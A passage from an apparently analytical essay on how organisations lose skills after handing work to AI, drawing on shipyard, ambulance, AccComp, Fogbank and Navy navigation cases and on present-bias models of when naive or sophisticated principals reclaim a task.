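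| Estimate | Lost each month | Experience left after a year | Time to lose half | Extra hours for the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, high | 25% | 3% | 2.4 months | 204% |
| Argote and colleagues, low | 15% | 14% | 4.3 months | 87% |
| Thompson, high | 6% | 48% | 11 months | 27% |
| Benkard | 4% | 61% | 17 months | 17% |
| Thompson, low | 3% | 69% | 23 months | 12% |
| Thompson, if the true rate is zero | 0% | 100% | never | 0% |

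Hidalgo infers from Thompson's range that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but this is true only at 6%, and at 3% it would take nearly two years. The choice of estimate matters a lot to a principal considering delay. After a year's stoppage, a yard would need about three times as many hours for its next ship at the highest estimate, but at most about a quarter more at any of Thompson's rates.

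Thompson's figures deserve more weight than the older ones because they use better records and account for more of the other things that changed. But the yards were building ships throughout the war, so a figure for a full idle year is an extrapolation. The rates also describe welding and assembly, and nobody has a comparable figure for a claims department or a tax office that has handed its work to an AI.

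Researchers cannot tell from a shipyard's output whether its workers were out of practice or the experienced ones had left. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated these causes by studying ambulance companies, whose records show which paramedics handled each call. They used all trauma-related ambulance runs in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Their version of the equation gives separate weights to the past experience of people who stay, whatever the company retains of the experience of people who leave, and the recent work of newcomers. Economists who had only company-wide data had to assume that a paramedic who left last year contributes as much to today's performance as an equally experienced one who stayed.

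Staff turnover accounted for about two-thirds of the forgetting at ambulance companies, and the fading of individual skills accounted for the rest. Turnover's share could well be smaller in a stable office, because ambulance companies struggle to keep their paramedics, whose work is stressful and poorly paid. An ambulance company also has to send whichever crew is near and free, so it cannot protect itself by saving the difficult calls for its best people.

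A principal can slow the decay of a person's skill with regular refreshers, but these don't help once that person has resigned, and keeping people may take better pay or working conditions. David and Brachet add that skill decay and turnover both do more harm at a company with poor records, since existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories with and new staff cannot draw on what their predecessors learned.

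### An accounting firm without its software

AccComp's managers dropped the fixed-asset program to put the whole company on one accounting system, not to regain a skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the managers did not fully understand how much of the work the program did or how much the accountants had come to rely on it.

The accountants could still open the old program offline and look up the past accounts of long-standing clients. They copied its tax forms into spreadsheets and tried to work out the rules from the numbers, which was enough for some of the simpler cases. The vendor's consultants helped with the most difficult ones. The firm also ran workshops on example cases and sent accountants on courses run by the chamber of commerce, and this time managers made attendance compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals as they went, for whoever needed to learn the work later.

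Skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change of system. There is no published figure for the money AccComp spent. The period was hard on the accountants, whose team leader remembered "really excruciating times". One accountant, who had mostly done general bookkeeping with some fixed-asset work, now spent most of the working day on fixed assets. The firm's reputation also suffered, with a client asking how it could trust AccComp's figures again.

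The timings are approximate. In the 2018 account, the firm had used the program for over a decade and noticed the missing allocations after about a year, while in the 2023 account the figures are seven years and "some months". For the earlier paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues could find only three people who had worked with both systems. One of them had never done fixed-asset accounting by hand, so some of the apparent recovery was that person learning the work for the first time.

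AccComp was also lucky that the vendor was still in business and willing to sell its expertise, that the old client files were still readable, and that the head of the unit was highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting. A firm whose AI supplier had closed or switched off an old model might have none of these advantages.

The accountants at AccComp saw no danger while the program was running, so nobody planned to take the work back and then put it off. The case is therefore evidence about what recovery takes rather than about procrastination. Afterwards, when the accountants pleaded for automatic fixed-asset functions in the new system, the managers deliberately resisted because they felt that people should have this ability. The firm tried again to automate the more repetitive steps only after skills had begun to recover. It also stopped relying on one person for answers and expected the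 whole team to supply the know-how, with the team leader as the last resort.

In an interview for the 2018 paper, the accounting manager was frustrated at losing the program but called the change perhaps "a good return to the roots". The manager also said that outsourced accounting has thin profit margins and that the manual work takes a lot of time. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught the team off guard. This position is reasonable for someone who wants staff to be able to do a task but doesn't want to pay them to do it every day.

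### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. In the early 1990s the United States decided to stop making it and dismantle the plant. It had no plan at the time to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that contains Fogbank. When it later did refurbish the W76, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, had to build a new production line, and many of the people who had set up the old one had retired.

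NNSA recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank, and ranked this among the highest risks to the whole programme, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NNSA therefore planned to build a new plant early enough to leave time for solving problems, test the process in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider developing an alternative material.

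NNSA carried out little of this on time. The new plant started about a year late because the construction schedule was unrealistic, people disagreed about how to apply safety guidelines, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the building work. NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned, so it missed the chance to improve the process before full production, and it turned to the alternative material only late. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008. The production problems cost NNSA $69 million on top of what it had already expected to spend on restoring production, and the Navy had to rearrange its logistics around the delay.

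There is some dispute about whether this was a case of lost knowledge. GAO wrote that NNSA had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. NNSA denied this in a set of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), insisting that it had never lost the recipe and had met only the usual difficulties of starting up a complicated process. It accepted that the retirements had made the job harder. In a separate commentary, the Center argued that GAO had documented terrible management, not a shortage of technical expertise.

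Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design the warheads, gave a different account from NNSA's in its own journal that year. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* draws attention to the article, titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The problem turned out to involve a trace impurity that the finished material needed, which the new plant removed by cleaning one of the ingredients more thoroughly than the old plant had. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written this down or taught it to a successor. NNSA may well have had the recipe, as it said, but following it in a modern plant did not give the same result.

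Mismanagement and lost knowledge could both have contributed to the delay. Full use of the pilot plant might have exposed the problem before it held up the warheads, and GAO thought NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost by following its plan.

Fogbank comes closer than AccComp to the delay O'Donoghue and Rabin describe, because NNSA foresaw the problem, drew up a plan and then fell behind. But GAO attributed the plant's delay to a poor schedule, a disagreement over safety and a manager without authority. These problems could also have delayed an agency with no tendency to put off unpleasant work. The years before the programme began do not count as procrastination, since nobody yet needed more Fogbank.

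### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

A navigator can work out a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars with a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn this in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it obsolete. It brought the requirement back in 2015 because the Navy had become worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. Unlike AccComp, which acted after a failure, the Navy was preparing for one that might happen.

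The Navy reclaimed celestial navigation as a fallback for officers who still navigate by satellite. The skill was also unusually easy to bring back after such a long break, because textbooks and tables set out the whole method, the positions of the stars had barely changed, and merchant navy officers had gone on learning it and could teach it. A principal whose work exists only inside one company has no such outside sources to relearn it from.

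An academy can resume teaching a subject much sooner than a fleet can become good at it, because each new officer still has to practise at sea. It is also unclear from the dates whether the Navy procrastinated. Officers may have wanted the subject back for years and kept putting it off, or they may have begun to take the threat seriously only shortly before 2015.

### Four ways the cost can grow

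The amount of work that another year of delay adds to taking a task back depends on how the organisation is losing its knowledge. The figures below are invented. They use the team of ten from the end of the previous section, whose members would need 500 working days in total to learn the task from scratch.

| How the cost grows | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
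| Steadily, as one expert a year is replaced by a newcomer | 140 | 180 | 300 | 500 |
| Towards a plateau, as the team forgets 5% a month | 230 | 354 | 477 | 499 |
| In a jump, when the last expert leaves in year 3 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Without limit, as the team forgets 5% a month and the task becomes 10% harder each year | 253 | 428 | 768 | 1,294 |

Steady growth is the easiest to plan for. Each time a newcomer replaces an expert, the total rises by 40 days, because a newcomer needs 50 days and an expert needs 10. A manager who knows the staff turnover can forecast next year's total fairly well. In this example, the growth stops after ten years, when there are no experts left to replace.

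The plateau comes from combining the shipyard equation with the ceiling on relearning. If learning from scratch costs F and the team keeps a share λ of its experience each month, then after t months:

reclaiming cost = F × (1 − λ^t)

With λ = 0.95 and F = 500, the first year of delay adds 230 days and the second adds 124. Years six to ten add only 22 in total. Most of the loss occurs early, when the principal has just handed the task over and is probably most pleased with the result. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that lost experience translates directly into relearning time.

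A jump in recovery time is harder to foresee. As long as one person can still teach the others, the team can regain the skill in 100 days. Each month of delay increases the expected recovery time by the chance that the expert leaves that month, multiplied by the size of the jump. If that chance is 2%, a month's delay adds an expected 8 working days, although in most months the principal will see no change. A second expert makes the jump much less likely, provided that they would not both leave for the same reason.

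AccComp's expert left because of the decision to drop the program, so the firm lost its teacher just as it began to need one. A principal who treats resignations as random may therefore underestimate the risk. People who have built their careers around running an automated system have less reason to stay when that system is dropped, which may be when the principal most wants their help.

Relearning a task costs at most as much as learning its current version from scratch, so the cost can keep growing without limit if the task gets harder while the AI is doing it. Fixed-asset rules in AccComp's country changed every year, and the vendor updated the program to match, so an accountant who remembered everything from 2008 would still have been out of date in 2015. An AI could widen this gap further if it lets a firm take on more clients, more complicated cases or shorter deadlines than people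 could manage unaided, because the firm's staff would never have done the job they were trying to take back.

An organisation that takes a task back must also find the hours to do it, which can get harder over time. AccComp's accountants had used the time the program saved for other work, and they still had that work to do after the program was gone.

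## When a naive principal never reclaims

Unlike the report in the four-Saturday example, a job without a deadline can stay undone for a very long time. The economist George Akerlof was living abroad and had to send a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz in the United States. According to The New Yorker, Akerlof woke up every morning for more than eight months and decided "that the next morning would be the day". He sent the clothes only when he could add them to another friend's shipment home.

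Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, argues that a series of small errors can add up to a large loss, and gives examples from saving, drug abuse and bureaucratic organisations. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, turn Akerlof's parcel story into a model. Sending the parcel is a one-time nuisance, while each day of delay causes a small loss because nobody can use the contents. A present-biased sender feels today's nuisance more strongly than tomorrow's. If the difference is larger than one day's loss, the sender waits, and the next day waits again for the same reason.

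The parcel was as easy to send in the eighth month as in the first, but the cost of taking a task back from an AI rises while the principal waits. Whether that pushes the principal to act depends on how fast the cost rises.

### The naif's rule

Suppose a principal can take a task back in any week, with no last date. Reclaiming it in week t costs c(t) at once and yields a benefit b in every later week, which is the insurance value p × L. With β and δ as before, a principal in week t values the two nearest options like this:

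reclaim now: −c(t) + βδb / (1 − δ)

reclaim next week: −βδc(t+1) + βδ²b / (1 − δ)

Each fraction is the sum of an endless series of weekly benefits. The naif needs to compare only these two options, because they expect to have no present bias from next week on. A principal without the bias would see that each week of waiting loses a benefit and raises the cost, and would act immediately if the job was worth doing.

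Both options include nearly all of the future benefits, so these cancel out when we subtract one line from the other. Only one week's benefit remains, and the naif waits when:

c(t) − βδc(t+1) > βδb

The left side is what the principal seems to save by reclaiming the task next week instead of now, and the right side is the week of benefit they miss. Neither side includes the total value of having the task back. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) stress the same point in *Choice and Procrastination* about their model with no deadline and a constant cost. People decide whether a job is worth planning based on its long-run benefit, but they decide whether to do it today based on what they would lose from a short delay.

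If the cost grows by a share g each week, the naif acts only when:

1 + g ≥ 1/(βδ) − b/c(t)

### An example in weeks

In this invented example, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 and b = 1, so one unit is a week's benefit. Reclaiming costs 10 units in week 0, and the cost grows by 2% a week.

With ordinary discounting, the future benefits are worth 0.99/0.01 = 99 in total. Reclaiming today costs only 10, so a time-consistent principal takes the task back at once. The naif gives the same benefits a weight of 0.7, which makes them worth 69.3, so reclaiming today has a net value of 59.3. This is far better than never reclaiming, but reclaiming next week has a net value of 61.5, so the naif plans to do that instead.

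| Week | Cost | Value of reclaiming now | Value of reclaiming next week | Naif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 59.3 | 61.5 | plans to act next week |
| 52 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | plans to act next week |
| 97 | 68.3 | 1.0 | 20.4 | plans to act next week |
| 104 | 78.4 | −9.1 | 13.2 | plans to act next week |
| 115 | 97.5 | −28.2 | −0.3 | drops the plan |

For almost two years, the naive principal would take the task back if the only alternative were never doing so. They wait only because they could also do it next week. From week 98, the cost is above 69.3, and they would rather never reclaim the task than do it now. They still plan to reclaim it the following week, because they expect to be free of the bias by then and to find the job worthwhile. In week 115, they see that the cost will pass 99 within a week. Above that cost, even an unbiased principal would leave the task with the AI,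 so the naive principal gives up the plan.

By the long-run measure, the naif has lost 89, the whole net value of acting in week 0, but never lost more than 2 by delaying a single week. This is Akerlof's pattern of small errors. It makes the problem hard to notice because the principal is right each week that one more week will do little harm.

The naif cares about the later benefits of taking a task back and makes a new plan every week to do so, but doesn't foresee wanting to put it off again when the time comes. This differs from the usual kind of short-sightedness. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), which models how AI affects skill, assumes users who maximise their short-term interest and ignore what AI does to their abilities. Such users would never plan to take a task back.

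### Why a rising cost may not help

With these numbers, the cost would have to grow by about 34% a week, rather than 2%, for the naive principal to act in week 0.

A rising cost affects a naive principal in two opposite ways. It gives the principal a reason to take the tasks back this week, before the cost rises further. But past growth has also made the cost larger, and the apparent saving from delay is proportional to the cost. Waiting a week seems to save 2.9 when the cost is 10 and 14.7 when it is 50, while the week of benefit given up counts for only 0.7 in both cases. The growth needed to prompt action therefore rises as the principal waits, from 34% a week at the start to 41% after a year and 43% by week 115, so slow growth raises the cost without ever prompting the principal to act.

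The same rule implies that a naive principal reclaims a task straight away if the cost is low enough. At 2% growth, the limit is about 2.4 weeks of benefit, whereas a time-consistent principal would reclaim at a cost of up to 99 weeks. A naive principal who considered reclaiming the task soon after handing it over, when people still remembered nearly everything, might well have done it, but once the cost passes 2.4 weeks, they never will.

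Growth of 34% a week is far faster than any organisation is likely to see. It would multiply the cost by about 3.6 in a month and by more than four million in a year. The estimates of organisational forgetting in the previous section ran from zero to 25% of experience a month, but a principal cannot compare those figures directly with g, because the forgetting rate is a share of the remaining knowledge and g is a share of the present cost. For the team of ten that forgets a steady 5% a month, the reclaiming cost rises by 95% between months 1 and 2, from 25 days to 49, but by only 6% between months 12 and 13.

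The estimates for idle shipyards allow a somewhat closer comparison. At the highest forgetting rate, the hours a yard needs for its next ship grow by roughly 2% for each idle week. At Thompson's rates, they grow by about half a per cent or less. Hours per ship are not the same as the cost of taking a task back, but these estimates suggest that growth of 2% a week, which the naif ignores, is already fast.

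A sudden increase in the cost of reclaiming can make the naif act if its date is known. If the last expert in the team of ten has resigned, the principal faces a fivefold increase in the final week, much more than the rule requires. The naif will then act, provided the job is still worth its cost that day. A small monthly chance that the expert will leave has no such effect, because the naif treats the expected increase like any other slow growth.

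### How long "now" lasts

The result depends heavily on the length of a period. In the model, a period is both how long the present lasts and how long a single delay takes, and the formula doesn't require it to be a week. The table below keeps β at 0.7 and converts the other numbers in the example to periods of different lengths.

| Length of "now" | Growth needed in that time | Growth at 2% a week | Naif in week 0 |
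|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 42% | 0.3% | waits |
| A week | 34% | 2% | waits |
| A month | 6% | 9% | reclaims |
| Three months | none | 29% | reclaims |

A naive principal who can delay only by a whole month gives up more than four weeks of benefit each time, but still discounts the cost for present bias only once. Waiting therefore looks worse than acting, and the principal takes the task back immediately. The margin is small with monthly periods, and a starting cost of 11 instead of 10 would make the principal wait. With three-month periods, the principal would act even if the cost were not rising.

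In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) regard the choice of period as an open problem for the field. A person's behaviour over a month may be the result of 30 daily decisions, each with a small bias. An economist who treats the month as a single decision will then estimate far too much impatience, and the estimate will not predict how the person chooses between today and a month from today. So a β measured over one interval cannot simply be applied to another, though the table does this.

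They also think that present bias is overwhelmingly a bias towards the immediate present. If so, the short periods are more realistic for someone who could begin relearning a task on any day. Such a person is also the most likely to put it off forever, because the next opportunity is always a day away.

### When the cost levels off

The naif in the weekly example gives up because the cost keeps growing until the task is no longer worth taking back. But the cost of relearning a skill usually levels off. If it does so below 99, the plan to take the task back next week always looks worthwhile, and the naif never abandons it.

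Suppose the cost settles at 50. In every later week, reclaiming the task immediately is worth 19.3 to the naive principal and reclaiming it the following week is worth 34.0, so they always plan to reclaim it next week and never do. The same happens if the cost settles at 80, although by then they would rather leave the task with the AI permanently than take it back today.

Endless postponement may be more dangerous than giving up on taking a task back. A principal who has given up knows that they depend on the AI and can look for other protection, such as a second supplier. One who expects to regain the skill in a few weeks has little reason to pay for such protection.

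*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) supports the idea of a plateau. It models lost skill as a switching cost that grows the longer people use AI before leaving it. In the model, AI users lose skill in proportion to how much they have left, so their skill falls quickly at first and then more slowly towards zero.

Lambiotte's users, unlike the naif, get stuck because they copy peers who are doing better and don't think ahead about how they would perform after switching. On a scale where an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. With Lambiotte's default settings, a population that already relies on AI goes back to unaided work only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 0.32, because anyone who tries working alone starts with almost no skill. A temporary period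 of low prices can therefore leave people dependent on AI after prices have gone back up. From outside, this population would look much like a group of naifs on a plateau, but none of its members plans to return to unaided work.

### How large the loss can become

The naif in the weekly example can lose at most 89, the value of the task, because they are free to walk away. Kleinberg and Oren also study people who must eventually finish. They represent a job as a network of steps, each with a cost. A naive person always takes the route whose total cost looks lowest from where they stand, counting the next step's cost in full and multiplying all later costs by β. After each step, they choose again in the same way.

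In their worst case, the person can finish at any step, and the cost of finishing rises by a constant factor with each step they wait. If that factor is below 1/β, the naif always waits, which is the rule above with b = 0 and δ = 1. With β = 0.7, the limit is about 1.43, so the naif never does a job whose cost grows by 40% a step, even though it costs 29 times as much after ten steps and 837 times as much after 20. In the four-Saturday example, costs grow by a factor of about 1.6 a week, which is below the limit of 2 for β = 1/2, so the naif keeps waiting there too.

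Kleinberg and Oren then prove that if a naif's loss grows exponentially with the number of steps, the network must contain a large copy of Akerlof's parcel problem, a long chain of postponements with a way to finish the job at each one. They conjectured that this structure is the worst case for a naive planner, and Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) confirmed it in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*. The very large losses therefore come from having many chances to do a job and being able to skip each one, not from the job's complexity alone. A principal who could take a task back in any week is in this position.

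Which version fits depends on whether the principal can abandon the task. AccComp could not, because its clients' tax reports still had to be filed after the program was gone. A firm in that position would face the whole accumulated cost, which in the weekly example rises from 10 in week 0 to 525 by week 200. The example holds b constant, although the damage that readiness would prevent may well grow as people forget more.

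Patience doesn't protect the naif either. A δ of 0.99 a week makes a benefit a year away worth only 59% of one today, which is implausibly impatient. With δ = 0.999, the benefits of reclaiming are worth 999 instead of 99, but the growth needed to prompt action barely changes, from 34% to 33% a week. The naif now keeps planning until week 232 and loses 989. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin also make the person more patient to prove that the harm from naive delay has no upper limit. They count a loss as small if it is below (1 − β)/β times the cost of the job, which is the most a person can lose by giving in to the bias once. In the original example this limit is 4.3, and the naif loses about 20 times as much.

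### Foreseeing part of the bias

Few people are as naive as the principal in the example, who does not expect to be biased next week. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe partial naivete with a second number, β̂ (beta-hat), the present bias a person expects to have in the future. A sophisticate has β̂ = β, a full naif has β̂ = 1, and a partial naif has a value in between.

A small error can be enough to cause endless delay. If the cost stays constant at 10, as in their model, and the true β is 0.7, reclaiming now is worth 59.3 to the principal. Reclaiming in four weeks is worth 59.8 and in five weeks 59.2, so the principal will accept a delay of four weeks but not five.

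Now suppose that the principal expects to have a β of 0.75 in future. Someone with that β would accept a delay of three weeks but not four, so the principal predicts that they will take the task back in every fourth week if they haven't already done so, say in weeks 4, 8 and 12. When week 4 comes, their bias is a little stronger than they predicted, and they are just willing to wait the four weeks until week 8, when they next expect to act. In week 8 they wait for week 12 for the same reason. This principal foresees five-sixths of their bias and still never takes the task back. If they expected a β of 0.73, they would correctly predict how much delay they will accept, and would act within a few weeks.

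O'Donoghue and Rabin prove both points in general. For any given job, a person close enough to full sophistication will do it, but for any degree of naivete, however slight, there is some job the person will put off forever. They conclude that economists should not assume full sophistication even if most people are nearly sophisticated.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's main result is that adding a better option can leave a naif worse off. Suppose the principal in the weekly example could also run a short refresher that costs 1 and brings a benefit of 0.6 a week, because staff would catch the worst errors. If this were the only option, the naif would do it immediately. But the full programme, which costs 10 and brings a benefit of 1 a week, is better in the long run. The naif values the refresher today at 40.6 and the full programme next week at 61.5, so they wait for the full programme and end up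 with neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin add that people may put off important goals more than trivial ones, because an important goal leads them to plan something more ambitious and costly. In the same way, a firm that regards a task as critical may hold out for a complete retraining plan.

### Would the naif not learn?

By week 50, the naive principal has promised 50 times to take the task back the following week, and has broken the promise each time. They would probably have stopped believing it by then, and if so, the endless delay comes only from the model's assumption that beliefs never change.

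O'Donoghue and Rabin partly accept this. In *Choice and Procrastination* they call infinite delay an artefact of a simple model, and they expect some people to eventually see that their plans are futile and do the job. But they suspect this learning is slow and does not carry over from one situation to another. In their 2015 article they note that people seem to predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet or write a referee's report tomorrow. Akerlof made the same wrong prediction about his parcel on at least 240 mornings.

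An experiment gives the objection more support than expected. In *Learning about One's Self*, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) gave 187 people a tedious job on two dates, such as moving sliders to set positions on up to 40 screens. Several days before each date, participants predicted whether they would complete at least 20 screens. At first, they put their chance of doing so on the second date at 61.4% on average. After seeing how much they did on the first date, they lowered this to 53.7%. The true figure was 43.6%, so they were still too optimistic, but they had revised their predictions by about as much as the evidence justified under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. Those who faced a different task on the second date learned just as well.

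A single experience therefore removed about 43% of their error. If each broken plan reduced a full naif's error about β by the same share, their expected β would fall from 1 to 0.73 after four failures, which is low enough for the principal in the constant-cost example to act. The calculation is rough, because the participants were predicting their effort rather than their β and had only one chance to learn. But it shows that a naif who learned from every missed week at this rate would not keep postponing for two years.

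People may learn more slowly outside the laboratory. The participants had a clear target and had to look back only a few days. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest that naivete may survive where people can blame their failures on something else, or remember them poorly or selectively. Akerlof likewise argued that people filter out information that conflicts with what they are already doing. A manager who keeps putting off retraining can blame the end of the financial year in March and a new client in April. These explanations may be true, which makes the pattern of delay harder to see.

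Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2023), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model a person who stubbornly underestimates such motives and revises their other beliefs instead. In many cases this person learns to predict their own behaviour well but keeps an unrealistic view of themselves. A principal who learned in this way might stop expecting to retrain next week, but drop the plan because they had wrongly concluded that retraining was never as useful as it had seemed.

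Theorists disagree about whether people eventually understand their own self-control problems. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, shows that even someone who learns rationally about their temptations may never understand them fully. Ali also identifies conditions under which they will, and concludes that it is reasonable to assume people become sophisticated in decisions about saving. Beliefs update automatically in that model, whereas Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, assume that a person has to stop and think about their past behaviour, which takes time they could have spent on the job. They can then put off the thinking as well, and never do the job. With some forms of time-inconsistency, this happens even if thinking has no drawback besides the time it takes. With the β and δ used here, it happens only if thinking has some further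 drawback, such as the discomfort of admitting to a weakness.

The strongest evidence, from the experiment, suggests that a principal who repeatedly fails to start a clearly defined job will often notice. A vague intention to rebuild skills at some point gives them much less to learn from, because no particular week counts as a failure.

Principals also have to recognise their bias early enough for it to help. In the weekly example, a principal who recognises it in week 20 faces a cost of about 15 and still clearly finds it worthwhile to take the task back that day. By week 98 the cost is 69.6, slightly more than the 69.3 at which the principal values the benefits, so one who recognises the bias then doesn't act. They now know that they will not act next week either, so they give up 17 weeks earlier than they would have without recognising the bias.

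## Whether a sophisticated principal acts early or gives up

A sophisticated principal knows about their bias from week 0, whereas the principal in the weekly example recognises it only in week 98. What the sophisticated principal does today therefore depends on when, if ever, they expect to reclaim the task. Someone who expects to reclaim it in two weeks can accept the delay. Someone who expects to put it off for a year may reclaim it now, and someone who expects never to reclaim it may stop trying.

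### Choosing by prediction

Economists usually treat a person as a different decision-maker, or "self", each week. Each self controls only that week's choice and gives later weeks less weight. The self in week 0 can predict whether the self in week 5 will reclaim the task, but cannot order it to.

A sophisticate's strategy lists "reclaim" or "wait" for every week. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin call the list a perception-perfect strategy if each week's entry is the best choice for that week's self, given the entries for all later weeks. Such a list is an equilibrium, because no self would gain by departing from their own entry. It includes weeks that the principal will never reach with the task undone, because predictions about those weeks affect earlier choices. For the four Saturdays, the sophisticate's list was wait, write, wait, write.

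In the weekly example, let s be the first week after t in which the list gives "reclaim". The self in week t reclaims when:

−c(t) + βδb/(1 − δ) ≥ βδ^(s−t) · [δb/(1 − δ) − c(s)]

The left side is the value of reclaiming now, and the right side is the value of waiting until week s. If no later self will reclaim, the right side is zero.

### A deadline made by the rising cost

Backward reasoning has to start from a final date, and models of procrastination often set one. Cerrone (2021), in *Doing It When Others Do*, gives the example of a student whose essay becomes more stressful to write as the deadline approaches. Nobody sets a deadline for taking a task back from AI, but if the cost keeps rising, there comes a last date when doing so is still worthwhile.

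In the weekly example, a biased principal would rather never reclaim the task than bear an immediate cost above 69.3. The cost passes that level in week 98, so the principal won't reclaim the task from then on. In week 97, the principal must therefore choose between reclaiming the task immediately and never reclaiming it, and reclaims it.

The self in week 96 can predict this. Reclaiming at once is worth 2.4 to them and waiting until week 97 is worth 21.3, so they wait. The selves in weeks 83 to 95 also wait. In week 82, waiting until week 97 would take 15 weeks and the cost would rise from 50.7 to 68.3, so reclaiming at once is very slightly better. All earlier selves can therefore expect the week 82 self to reclaim, and the same reasoning repeats from there.

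| Week | Cost | Value of reclaiming now | Value of waiting | Sophisticate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 68.3 | 1.0 | 0 (never) | reclaims |
| 83 | 51.7 | 17.6 | 18.7 (until week 97) | waits |
| 82 | 50.7 | 18.6 | 18.5 (until week 97) | reclaims |
| 70 | 40.0 | 29.3 | 30.0 (until week 82) | waits |
| 69 | 39.2 | 30.1 | 29.7 (until week 82) | reclaims |
| 2 | 10.4 | 58.9 | 58.3 (until week 7) | reclaims |
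| 1 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 (until week 2) | waits |
| 0 | 10.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 (until week 2) | waits |

Carrying this reasoning back to the start gives twelve weeks in which the principal would take the task back if the AI still had it: 97, 82, 69, 58, 48, 39, 31, 24, 18, 12, 7 and 2. The sophisticated principal therefore takes it back in week 2, at a cost of 10.4. This short delay loses 2.2 by the long-run measure, compared with 89 for the naive principal.

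The gaps between these weeks shrink from 15 to 5 towards the start because a delay seems to save less when the cost is low. In week 0, the principal would accept a delay of three weeks but not four. A sophisticate who starts at a cost of 10 will therefore reclaim by week 3, whatever they predict about the distant future. Foresight protects a principal much less once the cost has risen. A sophisticate who first considers the question in week 83 would wait 14 weeks and incur a cost of 68.3 instead of 51.7, a long-run loss of 20.6.

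Foresight can even make a biased person act sooner than an unbiased one would. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss that day's sports broadcast to do it. The broadcasts get better each day, with values of 3, 8 and 13. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written later. An unbiased person writes it on Saturday. A sophisticate with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday. A firm might similarly retrain its staff in a busy June because it doesn't trust itself to do so in a quiet August.

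### Costs at which nobody will act

Suppose the principal first considers taking the task back when doing so already costs 80. A time-consistent principal, who values the benefits at 99, would take it back and gain 19. For a biased principal, the cost is already above the cut-off of 69.3 and will only rise, so they will never take the task back, and a sophisticated principal knows this about themselves.

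| Cost when first considered | Time-consistent | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | reclaims at once | reclaims after 2 weeks | plans to for 115 weeks, then gives up |
| 51.7 | reclaims at once | reclaims after 14 weeks | plans to for 32 weeks, then gives up |
| 80 | reclaims at once | gives up at once | plans to for 10 weeks, then gives up |
| 100 | leaves it with the AI | leaves it with the AI | leaves it with the AI |

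When taking the task back costs 80, both biased principals end up without it and lose 19. The sophisticate's only advantage is being able to look for other protection ten weeks sooner.

In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin call a job "β-worthwhile" if the biased person would rather do it now than never, and they call it procrastination only when someone leaves such a job undone. By that definition, neither principal is procrastinating when the cost is 80. The long-run loss from giving up in this range is at most 99 − 69.3 = 29.7, which is also the most that someone with this bias could lose by giving in to the bias once on a job costing 69.3.

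The sophisticate who gives up is still dissatisfied with the outcome. When reclaiming the task costs 80, a guarantee that they will do so next week would be worth 12.1 to them, so they would welcome a commitment device, such as a retraining contract they could not cancel.

### When the cost levels off

The cost of relearning a skill may also level off. If it settles above 69.3, there is still a last week in which a self would take the task back. If it settles lower, at 50 for example, there is no last week, because the self in any later week would also take the task back if the alternative were never doing so.

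The sophisticate can consistently predict only that some selves will act and others will wait. If they predicted that no self would ever act, today's self would reclaim immediately for a gain of 19.3. If they expected every self to act, today's would leave the job to next week's. At a constant cost of 50, a self will accept a delay of up to 57 weeks but not 58, so a list with "reclaim" in every 58th week is an equilibrium.

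Nothing determines which week the cycle starts in, so there are 58 such equilibria, with the principal reclaiming the task anywhere from today to 57 weeks from now. In the slowest one, they lose 21.4 of the 49 that reclaiming today would be worth in the long run. The naif never acts and loses all 49. At a constant cost of 10, there are only five equilibria, and the principal loses 3.5 in the slowest. A principal who starts thinking about the task while the cost is climbing from 10 to a plateau of 50 still acts by week 3 in every equilibrium, because they would not accept a longer delay.

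A final date, however distant, would leave only one equilibrium, but the outcome would depend on the exact date. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that lengthening the horizon from 1,007 to 1,008 periods can postpone the job by one period. Few principals could predict to within a week how long an AI contract will matter to them.

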